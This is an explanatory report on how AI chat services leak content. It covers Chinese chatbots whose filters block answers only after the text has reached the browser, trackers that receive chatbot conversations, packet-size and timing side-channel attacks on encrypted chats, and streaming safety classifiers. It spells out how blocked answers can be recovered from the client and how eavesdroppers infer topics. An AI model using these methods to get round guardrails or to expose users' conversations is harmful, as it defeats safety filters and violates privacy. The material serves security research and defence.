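A service with search switched on receives the question, searches the web and then writes an answer. Ablove and colleagues found blocking at all three stages. An input block stops the question before the search begins. A search block comes just before or just after the service sends its search results to the client. An output block comes once the answer has started to arrive.

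| Service | Queries it blocked at least once, out of 240 | Output blocks as a share of all its blocks | What the client received when the service blocked the output | What the screen ended up showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 79% | The full answer | A fragment, sometimes only a word or two |
| Kimi | 117 | 53% | A clearly shortened answer | An error message |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 62% | On average, close to a full-length answer | An error message |
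| Qwen | 62 | 26% | On average, close to a full-length answer | An error message |
| Doubao | 14 | 11% | Most of the answer | A refusal that looked like an ordinary reply |

The experts chose the questions to provoke blocking, so Baidu-Chat's 186 out of 240 is a poor guide to how often blocking happens in everyday conversations. The counts cover only filters outside the model, but a model can also refuse or distort the truth because of its training, so Doubao's low figure doesn't mean that it answered freely. When asked in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, Qwen described a normal rotation of officials in one run and cited reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. No filter intervened in any of the five runs.

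The totals and shares that Ablove and colleagues report imply roughly 800 output blocks in the 6,000 tests. In these cases, all five services had sent at least part of the answer, partly because the researchers counted a block as an output block only if some of the answer had arrived. If a service wrote an answer, checked it on its own server and discarded it, the researchers would have seen only a refusal in the browser and classed it as a block at an earlier stage. The amount of text that arrived is therefore more informative than the fact that some did.

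For DeepSeek and Qwen, cut-off answers were on average nearly as long as the answers they let through. This fits press reports of DeepSeek deleting long answers seconds after finishing them. It doesn't prove that each blocked answer was nearly complete, because the two groups of answers were replies to different questions, and sensitive questions may call for longer replies than harmless ones. DeepSeek's cut-off answers also varied much more in length than its full ones, so some users will have received far less than the average suggests. Kimi usually stopped earlier, so the client received a shorter part of the answer.

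Baidu-Chat's server instead sent the whole answer, but the page displayed only the beginning. In a talk about the study, Ablove and colleagues showed a reply about the Cultural Revolution. The page displayed a single sentence on how the movement had changed Chinese society. The hidden text went on to describe ideological education and Mao's consolidation of power.

Baidu-Chat sent no explicit error in these cases, so the researchers had to rule out a slow browser as the cause. Their evidence was that particular queries were cut short repeatedly. That is convincing for the 13 queries that Baidu-Chat cut in all five runs, but less so for a query that it cut only once. Baidu-Chat accounts for about half of all the output blocks, so correcting any such mistakes would noticeably lower the total.

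### Search results that arrived before the block

When a service blocked an answer after completing a search, it had already sent the user's browser every link it had found. Kimi returned 27 links per query on average, Baidu-Chat about 24, DeepSeek 18, Doubao 6 and Qwen 5. In 121 cases, Kimi sent the links and then showed the user a refusal without starting an answer. Baidu-Chat did so in 69 cases.

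Some of the links led to sites that people in mainland China can't normally open. Ablove and colleagues listed the ten domains that each service returned most often, which gave 33 distinct domains. They found that China's national firewall blocks seven of these, including Wikipedia and the New York Times. A link to a blocked site is less useful than an answer, but readers can still learn from its title and address that the material exists.

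DeepSeek also blocked its output more often when it searched. It did so in 73.5% of the tests in which it completed a search, compared with 11.7% of those in which it skipped one. Foreign news pages may have brought sensitive facts into the answer, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly for the questions most likely to trigger blocking. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The client received the search links as well as the answer.

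### Why output blocks were erratic

Input blocking was highly consistent. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. Output blocking was much less consistent. Of the 349 queries blocked at the output stage at least once, counted separately for each service and language, only 29 were blocked there in every run. The other 320 avoided an output block at least once, although Kimi and Baidu-Chat may have stopped some of them at the search stage instead.

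The difference probably comes from the text each filter checks. An input filter checks the same text in every run, while an output filter checks an answer that the model words differently each time, sometimes leaving out the detail that would trigger a block. Questions with only one possible answer support this explanation. DeepSeek blocked its reply to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs in each language, and a correct reply can hardly avoid naming Xi Jinping.

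However, input filters were consistent only when a question's wording stayed the same. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English. Qwen's input filter blocked the English versions of two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but Qwen usually answered the Chinese versions of both in full.

Blocking at the input stage leaks no answer because the service has not yet run a search and the model has not written anything. Baidu-Chat almost never blocked at this stage, but 38 times it stopped after announcing a search and before sending any results, which also leaked no answer.

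Services can't rely on input blocking alone, because an innocent question can lead to a forbidden answer. To keep Xi Jinping's name out of its replies, a service would have to reject a simple factual question, as Kimi did when asked in Simplified Chinese. A model can also invent something forbidden in reply to a harmless prompt, and a filter that checks only the prompt can't catch that.

### Why hiding text fails against the person who receives it

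The browser must decrypt an answer on the recipient's own machine before displaying it, so the recipient can keep whatever the server sends, including text that the page never shows. Stronger encryption wouldn't change this, because the browser would still have to decrypt the answer.

Against anyone who records what the browser receives, this makes Baidu-Chat's method no safer than retraction, even though the hidden text never appears on screen. That person also gets more text from Baidu-Chat than from Kimi, which stopped sending it. Baidu-Chat's method does work better than retraction against casual readers, who can't read or photograph the hidden text.

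Web developers know this mistake from ordinary databases. *API 03:2019 — Excessive data exposure*, an entry in a list of common flaws in the interfaces programs use to exchange data, describes a server that sends complete records and leaves the app to show only the parts a user should see. It advises, "Never rely on the client to filter data!" The server should send only what the client needs.

Removing sensitive data before sending a response is easier for a database than for a chatbot. A company knows in advance that a customer record contains a private address, so it can leave the address out without delaying the response. The operator of a chat service doesn't know what an answer contains until the model has written it and the classifier has checked it, so it can remove text before sending only by making users wait.

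The withheld material in this study was political information, and many readers will be glad that it got through. But the same design would also leak a colleague's medical records or instructions for making a weapon if the policy were meant to withhold those.

### How far the results reach

The study covers one week and the services of one country. The researchers accessed the services from the United States, after smaller checks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 had shown no difference in how the filters worked. They took no measurements inside mainland China, where a service could treat users differently.

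The makers of DeepSeek-V3, Kimi 1.0 and Qwen 2.5 Max have also replaced those models since the tests, and Baidu-Chat began offering DeepSeek's models alongside its own. In their talk, Ablove and colleagues warned that the leaks were "not guaranteed to persist long-term", and they report no fix by any of the five companies. A newspaper columnist saw DeepSeek delete an answer mid-sentence as late as January 2026, but nobody has published a repeat of the full comparison.

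Filters can change a great deal in a few months. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested how often Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer questions about elections in 2024. When they retested it three months later with 50 questions about the European Parliament election, the refusal rate had dropped from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Microsoft had not announced the change, and the researchers found it by chance. They recorded whether Copilot displayed a refusal, but not whether its browser page received the withheld answers.

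The March 2025 figures show that widely used services made this mistake, and they measure how large it was at the time. They can't be used to estimate how much DeepSeek or Qwen leaks today, or how often American services make the same mistake.

### Conversations that leave through the web page

Text in the browser can also reach companies the user never meant to contact. Ablove and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek and Kimi both sent usage data, including user and session identifiers, to a monitoring service owned by ByteDance, which runs the rival Doubao. Two studies from 2026 checked whether the data that chatbot pages send to other companies includes the conversations themselves. Such sharing is a separate problem from late filtering because it affects ordinary chats that break no policy.

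For *Tracking Conversations* (April 2026), Jazlan, Wang and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots and gave each the same prompt, "pregnancy test near me". They chose it because it reveals both a health concern and an interest in the user's location. They recorded the browser's traffic until the reply was complete, then searched it for the prompt, the reply, the chat's title and link, and the account holder's name and email address.

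Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one outside company, and 47 companies received information in total. Much of it was less revealing than the conversation itself. Fifteen chatbots shared the chat's link or identifier, which shows that a conversation exists but not what it was about. Sharing a link is more serious if anyone who has it can open the conversation.

Three of the chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session replay tool, which records what a page displays, including chatbot conversations, so that the site's owner can watch how people use it. All three companies' privacy policies name some outside recipients, but none mentions Clarity. Genspark also sent the whole prompt to Google Maps to draw a map.

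*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot sites between 6 and 20 May, including 17 that specialise in health, law or education. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact prompt. Among the general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked some of the conversation, and 11 of those also gave trackers the user's email address, so trackers could link the subject of a chat to a person.

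The titles leaked because tracking scripts routinely read the title of the page they run on. On a news site, that title is a headline, but many chatbots give each conversation a title that summarises the user's question, so the script collects the summary. Bekos and colleagues regard this as inadvertent. They also note that a service may create the title only after the first prompt, so a test that stops there can miss it. Their own sessions included a second chat and a switch back to the first.

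Bekos and colleagues tested more than twice as many sites as the April study and did more on each one, so the two studies don't show that the number of chatbots leaking prompts tripled in a month. The April study's count of three also covers only chatbots that leaked text through session replay. Kimi put the prompt in the page title, and Google's advertising service received it from there.

Both studies used settings that allow a good deal of tracking. Jazlan and colleagues used Chrome, which lacked the tracking protection built into Safari and Firefox, and Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request. Jazlan and colleagues also left out mobile apps and did not examine how sites ask for consent. Neither study could observe what the receiving companies did with the data. A separate investigation, summarised in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*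 (2026), also found trackers from Meta, Google, TikTok and others on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. It describes the exposure of conversation data as potential.

Neither team tested what happens to a retracted answer. But if a session replay tool copies an answer while it is on the screen, removing the answer from the user's page won't remove it from the tool's records. A company that relied on retraction could then have given a forbidden answer to an outside firm as well as to the user.

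Site owners can prevent most of this tracking without giving up analytics. Jazlan and colleagues advise them to keep prompts out of page titles, remove chat identifiers from the links they report, and keep session replay off conversation pages or at least mask the text. The researchers also tested the seven chatbots in their sample that offered a private chat, and found that no conversation content or identity reached an outside company in that mode. On Claude and Mistral, for example, a customer-support tool received the user's name and email address in a normal chat but not in a private one. The three chatbots that sent conversation text to Clarity had no private mode.

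Keeping a chat private does not protect it from a browser extension, which can read the page however the site's owner has configured it. Koi's investigation centred on Urban VPN Proxy, an extension with about 7.3 million users according to The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats and selling them*. According to The Star's *Cybersecurity experts warn that this browser extension is selling your chats* (2025), Koi found that an update in July 2025 had enabled the extension to collect conversations from eight AI services. Browsers install such updates automatically, so people who had chosen the extension for its VPN got the new code without doing anything, and it collected conversations even when the VPN was off. Koi told anyone who had used those services after 9 July with the extension installed to assume that the company behind it had their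 conversations and had shared them with others.

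## Experiments on what encrypted traffic reveals about an answer

Since 2024, researchers have shown that an eavesdropper on the network can sometimes work out the topic of an encrypted AI chat, and occasionally much of its wording, from the sizes and timing of the packets. These attacks threaten the user's privacy, but they don't give the user forbidden text, because the eavesdropper is a third party guessing at an answer that the server is already sending to the user. None of the studies described here examined answers that a guardrail withdrew.

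### What encryption leaves visible

Browsers and apps usually protect chats with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS hides what a message says but roughly preserves its length. McDonald and Bar Or express this as a simple sum:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

If a service sends each token in its own packet, the packet sizes follow the lengths of the tokens. Suppose an assistant writes "The cat sat on the mat." Each word and the full stop are normally one token each. Ignoring spaces and assuming 100 bytes of overhead per packet, an observer would see packets of 103, 103, 103, 102, 103, 103 and 101 bytes. Subtracting the overhead gives token lengths of 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 1 characters.

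"The dog lay in the sun." and "You can die of the flu." produce the same sizes, so the observer can't tell a children's story from a medical warning by the lengths alone. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a woman has two things, one with a four-letter name and the other with a five-letter name. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter ones, so nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences fit those lengths.

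But most of those sentences are unlikely in context. After an answer explains how to apply itch cream, the next sentence is more likely to be about how often to use it than about the flu. AI assistants also repeat themselves, often opening with the same warnings and polite phrases. Weiss and colleagues found that their attack often reconstructed distinctive phrases such as "Yellowstone National Park" perfectly.

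### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Weiss and colleagues used a language model to turn token lengths back into text, and tested the method on 10,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. They reported reconstructing 27% of the answers' opening segments, which are usually about a sentence long, and inferring the topic of 53%. Over whole answers, the method captured the topic in 38% of cases and came close to the original meaning and wording in 9%. It reproduced 13% of the openings and 1% of the whole answers exactly.

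The opening often reveals the subject, so these results are still serious for anyone asking about an illness or a divorce. But the researchers' test for inferring a topic was generous. They used software that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. They chose that threshold after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the content of the originals. For example, they counted a sentence about alcohol damaging the liver as recovered when the reconstruction said that alcohol disturbs sleep. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health, but would get the health problem wrong.

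The success rate fell from 53% to 28% on subjects unlike those the researchers had prepared for. On traffic from four real services run by OpenAI and Microsoft, they identified the topic of the answer's opening in 18% to 53% of cases. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's developer interface, which sent tokens in pairs, so an observer saw only the combined length of each pair.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives slightly higher headline figures, 29% and 55%, which come from the preprint of the same study. Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, reproduced the researchers' examples, but accuracy varied greatly on other answers and models. They also point out that an eavesdropper cannot check a guess. A wrong reconstruction can read as smoothly as a correct one, which limits the use of reconstructions as evidence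 against a particular person.

### Detecting one topic among many

McDonald and Bar Or asked a narrower question, whether a conversation was about one chosen topic. An attacker can answer it without knowing the length of each token, so an attack can still work when a service sends several tokens together.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and kept 20 to test the detector on wordings not used to train it. For comparison, they used up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They ran the experiment on 28 models from providers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Amazon, before any provider had responded to the findings.

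**Recall** is the share of money-laundering conversations that the detector flags, and **precision** is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. A more cautious detector usually has higher precision and lower recall. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two measures into one score, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over every level of caution. A perfect detector scores 100%. Random guessing scores about 50% in this experiment because nearly half the conversations were about money laundering.

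Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%, so the detector almost always ranked the money-laundering conversations above the others. The written summary puts all 17 above 98%, but only 13 are that high in the detailed scores. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked least, with a score of 71%.

Sending several tokens at once gave only limited protection. The attack still scored about 99% against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which sent more than four tokens at a time. It scored 91% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six, and 84% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55.

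### Why rare topics cause false alarms

In the experiment, nearly every second conversation was about money laundering. On a real network, almost none would be, and a detector that looks excellent in the laboratory can then become nearly useless. If there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, precision is:

precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

Here r is recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations wrongly flagged. A hypothetical detector might find half of the target conversations and wrongly flag one in a thousand unrelated ones. If target and unrelated conversations are equally common, its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 99.8%. If unrelated conversations outnumber target ones 10,000 to 1, a million unrelated conversations produce 1,000 false alarms while the 100 target conversations produce 50 correct flags, so precision falls to about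 5%.

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could detect 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. Microsoft, where both researchers work, gives a wider range of 5% to 50% because eight models kept 100% precision even when the detector caught half of the target conversations.

These estimates are fragile. At 50% recall, the other 20 models all have a precision of 10.5% or lower. This gap below 100% is what one would expect if the test included about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total, because a single false alarm among them would lower the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%. A score of 100% therefore means that the detector raised no false alarms in a couple of thousand unrelated conversations. A detector that wrongly flags one conversation in 5,000 would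 achieve that score more often than not, yet its precision on the real network would be 20%.

McDonald and Bar Or say that the figures are projections and advise interpreting them cautiously. They also say a real eavesdropper might do better, because their detector improved with more examples and they tested only single questions, whereas a long conversation produces more traffic to analyse. Someone watching the same person for weeks could also wait for several flags before acting. However, real traffic is more varied than questions from one website, and one narrow legal question may be easier to recognise than a broad subject such as political dissent.

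### Patterns left by faster generation

Some leaks come from speculative decoding, a technique that makes models faster. A small model or a lookup in stored text guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses together. The service can send several tokens at once if the guesses are right, but only one if they are wrong. Predictable passages therefore arrive in bigger groups than surprising ones, and the sequence of group sizes partly distinguishes one answer from another.

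*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that sequence could identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. When the model was set to vary its wording very little, the researchers identified the question in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the version of speculative decoding. With much more varied wording, the range was 24% to nearly 100%. The most resistant version ran on a server more than 1,500 miles from the user, so these results don't depend on ideal network conditions.

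Knowing the 50 possible questions in advance is a large advantage. When Wei and colleagues rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40% at best. In a harder test, the eavesdropper had only a list of common diseases, not the real questions. Wei and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it named a disease with similar symptoms. The eavesdropper succeeded in 23% to 36% of cases, against 6% for random guessing, but would still be wrong most of the time.

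Wei and colleagues also found a different leak, which a user of the service could exploit. One version of speculative decoding takes its guesses from a store of text, and a user who could see which guesses succeeded could infer passages in the store. If the company had filled the store with private documents or other people's chats, those would be exposed. The remedy is to fill it only with public text. The leak does not give the user an answer that a guardrail has blocked.

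### Leaks that don't need streaming

An answer sent all at once has no sequence of packets to follow, but an observer can still measure its total length and how long it takes to arrive. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) showed that these measurements can also reveal information about the answer. A model takes roughly the same time to generate each token, so the waiting time gives an estimate of how many tokens it wrote.

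This matters for translation because models split some languages into smaller pieces, or tokens, than others. One of the three translation models in the study needed about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. If two translations are the same length but one took twice as much time to generate, the slower one is probably in a language that the model splits into smaller tokens. The researchers considered a person's language private because it can reveal their nationality or ethnicity.

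They tried to identify the target language from the lengths and timing of 50 translations. Over a real network, average precision was between 76% and 83% for the three models, each tested on at least ten languages. Chinese and Russian were always identifiable, but Spanish and Italian were much harder to identify. For one model, only 39% of guesses of Italian were right. An eavesdropper who saw only one translation would have much less information.

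In their other experiment, models sorted texts into one of two categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and explained each choice. Explanations for one category tended to be longer. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used response times alone to infer GPT-4o's choice correctly in about 75% of cases, compared with about half by guessing. Their prompt included examples that exaggerated the difference in length, so an ordinary application might leak less. GPT-4o's response time also correlated weakly with its token count (0.37, compared with at least 0.98 for models on the researchers' own machine), and they had to correct for changes in the server's speed.

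A service that uses delayed release for moderation therefore still exposes the total length and the waiting time. To hide both, the service would have to make every answer as long and as slow as the longest one. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimated that this would almost double the average wait for the model that handled Korean inefficiently, and add about 13% for the other two. For the sorting task, they tried asking for a 60-word explanation. This reduced correct inferences from 88% to 62% for GPT-4o but did not reduce them for Google's Gemma 2.

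### How well the defences work

Besides padding and batching, streaming services can use packet injection, which adds decoy packets that contain no part of the answer. The table gives the measured effect of each defence on an eavesdropper's success.

| Defence | Tested by | Attack's score without it | Attack's score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
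| Batching, 5 tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small groups |
| Injected packets | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | Up to 100% | About 2% to 34% | Five to eight times the text data |
| Padding to a fixed 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | Up to 100% | 2% | 230 times the text data |
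| Batching, 20 steps of generation | Wei and colleagues | 49% to 100% | 9% to 52% | Longer gaps between updates |

The two sets of scores can't be compared because they measure different tasks. McDonald and Bar Or's scores are for detecting one topic, where random guessing is right about 50% of the time. Wei and colleagues' scores are for identifying which of 50 questions was asked, where random guessing is right 2% of the time.

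The small improvements in the first three rows are also close to a worst case. McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because it was both easy to attack and unusually resistant to the defences. For most of the other models they tested, sending five or more tokens together removed most of the risk. Grouping five tokens adds little delay, since at fifty tokens a second the screen would still update ten times a second. A service that already releases text a sentence at a time for its guardrail also gets this protection.

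Random padding hides the length of any one token well, but over a long answer the extra data averages out, so the total size still indicates how much the model wrote. It also doesn't hide timing. Padding every packet to the same size is stronger, if that size has room for several tokens. Wei and colleagues found that making each token the same length wasn't enough with speculative decoding, because the number of tokens in a packet still varied.

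Fixed padding adds less traffic in practice than the figure of 230 times suggests, because that figure counts only the text, and a token contains only about four characters. If each packet also carried 100 bytes of formatting, the total would grow about elevenfold. An answer sent in 500 packets would then take up roughly half a megabyte, about as much as a photograph on a web page. A single user would hardly notice the extra data, but a company sending billions of answers would.

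Decoy packets make a conversation's topic much harder to identify only when there are many of them. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated decoys while trying to identify which of ten medical or legal topics a conversation was about. Adding one decoy for every five real packets lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. Adding one for every real packet reduced it to between 12% and 39%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

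The researchers also estimated how accurate the attack would be if padding hid the lengths completely but left visible how many tokens arrived together. For GPT-4o, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. For DeepSeek's model, whose groups of tokens varied more with the content, it was still 73% on medical topics and 54% on legal ones. Padding that protects one vendor's service may therefore not protect another's.

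### What vendors fixed and what still leaked

Weiss and colleagues told the affected companies about the token-length leak in February 2024. Most acknowledged it and changed their systems within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic hadn't replied after six weeks of messages. Cloudflare added random padding to the AI models it hosts and to a gateway that relays answers from other companies' models. Cloudflare had seen no malicious use of the leak.

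OpenAI was among the companies that responded in 2024 and paid the researchers a reward. Yet in 2025 McDonald and Bar Or found that OpenAI's developer interface was sending about one token at a time, and they could detect the target topic almost perfectly. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues, this was possible because OpenAI and other large companies had protected their own chatbots but not the interfaces that developers use to build other products.

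McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral now add random text of varying length to each streamed piece. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending tokens in groups, probably to reduce the number of messages rather than to protect privacy.

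Only Microsoft's fix has a published measurement. Padding reduced the detector's score for GPT-4o mini on Azure from 97.5% to 92.9%, and Microsoft concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk. The rarity of sensitive topics supports that conclusion, even though 92.9% is still a high score. In the main experiment, the detector scored 93.4% for the same model without padding. If it caught a tenth of the target conversations there, its projected precision was only 2.3%, so nearly all its flags would have been false alarms.

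That comparison also shows a weakness in the evidence, because two measurements of the same unpadded model differ by about four points, nearly as much as the reduction Microsoft credits to padding. The company tested the padded and unpadded versions in parallel, which makes the comparison fairer, but it was evaluating its own product against an attack by its own employees. McDonald and Bar Or say that better methods could change the conclusion.

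A fix at the AI company may also fail to protect the connection to the person using the chatbot. Suppose a clinic builds an advice service on another company's model. The AI company pads the answer, but the clinic's server removes the padding and forwards the text to the patient one token at a time. Someone on the patient's Wi-Fi sees only this unpadded traffic. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested chatbots built this way and picked the right topic out of ten in 89% to 92% of cases, even though the AI companies were padding or batching their answers.

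They sorted AI services into seven types and judged only one fully protected, the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. They tested the other six, and all of them leaked. They identified the topic in 73% of medical and 81% of legal conversations on GPT-4o's developer interface. They describe that interface as having no padding, but McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI added it in August 2025, so the tests may predate the change.

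Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct both the user's question and the answer, and reported success in 95% of cases on average. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original, which was easy to achieve with their medical data because the questions all followed one form. Their starting guess for a medical question, taken from a similar conversation, already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning, and the full attack raised this to 0.96 at best.

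The legal answers are a better test. For DeepSeek's chatbot, the character-by-character match between the eavesdropper's reconstruction and the original rose from 42% to 90%. For GPT-4o's developer interface, the match rose only to 49%, and the reconstruction was slightly further from the original in meaning than the starting guess had been.

Users have few ways to protect themselves. Microsoft recommends avoiding very sensitive topics on untrusted networks, choosing a provider that has fixed the leak, turning streaming off where possible, or using a VPN. A VPN makes the chat harder for someone on the same Wi-Fi to pick out, but packets still travel between the VPN company's server and the AI service with their sizes unchanged.

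None of the 2026 research described here tested the vendors' fixes. The newest study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), covered 60,000 exchanges with ten models that the researchers ran on their own server. Using only the traffic of the answer, they correctly identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as summarising a text or writing code, 67.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The figure is 76.7% in the paper's summary, but 67.4% throughout its detailed results. Code and mathematics were the hardest to tell apart, probably because both produce answers in similar steps.

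The size of the user's message was enough to identify the kind of request in 52% of cases, since a text to be summarised is usually longer than a riddle. Padding the answer would not hide the size of the user's message. Pouryousef and colleagues consider this result a shortcut created by their choice of requests, so they left the user's message out of their main test.

They also examined groups of AI agents working together on ten kinds of task, including fixing software and analysing contracts. Using all the traffic between the agents and the model, they identified the kind of task in about 85% of cases. Without any measure of size, they used only the order of the messages and their timing, which padding alone would not hide, and were still right in 54% to 59% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

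## Tests of classifiers that judge an answer before it is finished

Padding and batching make it harder for an outsider to guess a chat's topic, but they don't keep forbidden text from the user who asked for it. Blocking that text requires a classifier that can recognise a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. Research teams have built several since 2025 and report high scores, but the scores are hard to compare because the teams use different definitions of catching an answer in time.

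### Why unfinished answers are hard to judge

Most safety classifiers are trained on complete answers, each with one label for the whole text. They judge a fragment as though it were a complete answer. Li and colleagues argue that this makes them slow to stop harmful answers, because they perform better with more of the text.

Whole-answer labels also make training on openings inconsistent. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless sentence about cleaning products, but one goes on to explain how to remove a stain and the other how to poison someone. In training, the classifier sees the same opening labelled "harmless" once and "harmful" once. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that ordinary training would push the classifier towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that opening.

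A classifier can also react too soon to a single word. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that stops an answer about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose".

Results from Yu and colleagues suggest how large the problem is. They tested WildGuard, a classifier for complete answers, on their own collection of conversations. On complete answers, its F1 score was 95.4%. **F1** combines precision and recall, the measures that McDonald and Bar Or used for their eavesdropping detector, into one score:

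F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. But when WildGuard checked answers from the same collection after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones at least once. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard for streamed text from the makers of Alibaba's Qwen models, flagged 13%. Some of WildGuard's false alarms probably come from repeated checking, because a classifier that checks a 20-sentence answer after each sentence has 20 chances to stop it by mistake.

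### Stopping late or stopping harmless answers

A classifier produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold for stopping an answer. A low threshold stops harmful answers sooner but also stops more harmless ones. Comparing two classifiers is therefore fair only if both stop about the same number of harmless answers.

Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) made that comparison in *Run One, Get Two* for three guards small enough to run on a user's own computer. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of 1,703 harmless answers. They then ran the guards on 813 unsafe answers and measured the detection delay, the number of tokens between the start of the unsafe content and the alarm. They repeated the test with the limit on flagged harmless answers lowered to 1%.

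| Guard | How it works | Caught at 5% false alarms | Median delay | Caught at 1% false alarms | Median delay | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | A separate model reads the answer | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens | 86% |
| SingProbe | A small classifier reads the writing model's internal values | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens | 1.6% |
| ToRA | The writing model's own layers do a second, adapted calculation | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens | 3.5% |

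With the stricter limit, Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 39% of the unsafe answers instead of 15%, and it was slower to catch the rest. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, a service that produced a million harmless answers a day would cut off 10,000 of them.

Zibakhsh and colleagues developed ToRA, which nearly matches the separate guard with a small fraction of the computation. They tested it only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They used Qwen3Guard-Stream to mark where harm began in the training data, so ToRA may have learned some of that guard's mistakes.

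Some guards wait for confirmation before they stop an answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream waits for two unsafe tokens in a row. Li and colleagues' guard lets the operator choose how many harmful tokens, k, must accumulate. A higher k stops fewer harmless answers but lets more of each harmful one through.

### Quickest change detection

Statisticians study this trade-off in the theory of **quickest change detection**, which factories use for quality control. Suppose a machine fills bottles correctly until, at some unknown moment, a valve starts to slip. The amount in each bottle varies a little even when the machine works, so one odd bottle isn't enough to show a fault. The goal is to find the rule that raises the alarm as soon as possible after the change while rarely raising it before.

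The theory uses two measures. The average run length to a false alarm is the average time before the rule wrongly reports a change. The expected detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm.

The standard rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each new token, it asks how much more likely the token's measurements would be after the change than before it. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

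new total = max(0, old total + log(likelihood after the change / likelihood before it))

Suppose seven tokens contribute −1, −2, +1, −1.5, +2, +1.5 and +2 to a running total that cannot fall below 0, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. The totals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 3.5 and 5.5. The suspicious third token has no lasting effect because the fourth cancels it. If the change came at the fifth token, the alarm sounds at the seventh, which is the third token of the new passage.

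No rule can beat a certain minimum delay, which for rare false alarms is roughly:

minimum delay = ln(tokens between false alarms) / evidence per token

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to answers in which a model starts making things up. Itkin estimated that each invented token supplied 3.5 units of evidence on average. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is ln(100) / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Making false alarms 100 times rarer would only double this minimum, because it grows with the logarithm of the average number of tokens between false alarms.

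Real detectors did much worse on 2,700 test answers. The best took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the invented passages they caught, and a simpler one that judged each token separately took 31. At this false-alarm setting, every detector caught fewer than a third of the invented passages. When Itkin included the missed ones, the delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Invented passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so many would have ended before a detector reacted.

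One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far too many for a chat service. The test answers averaged about 120 tokens. If false alarms occurred independently, about 70% of accurate answers would have at least one. Itkin calculates that stopping only 1% of accurate answers would require a rate of about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens.

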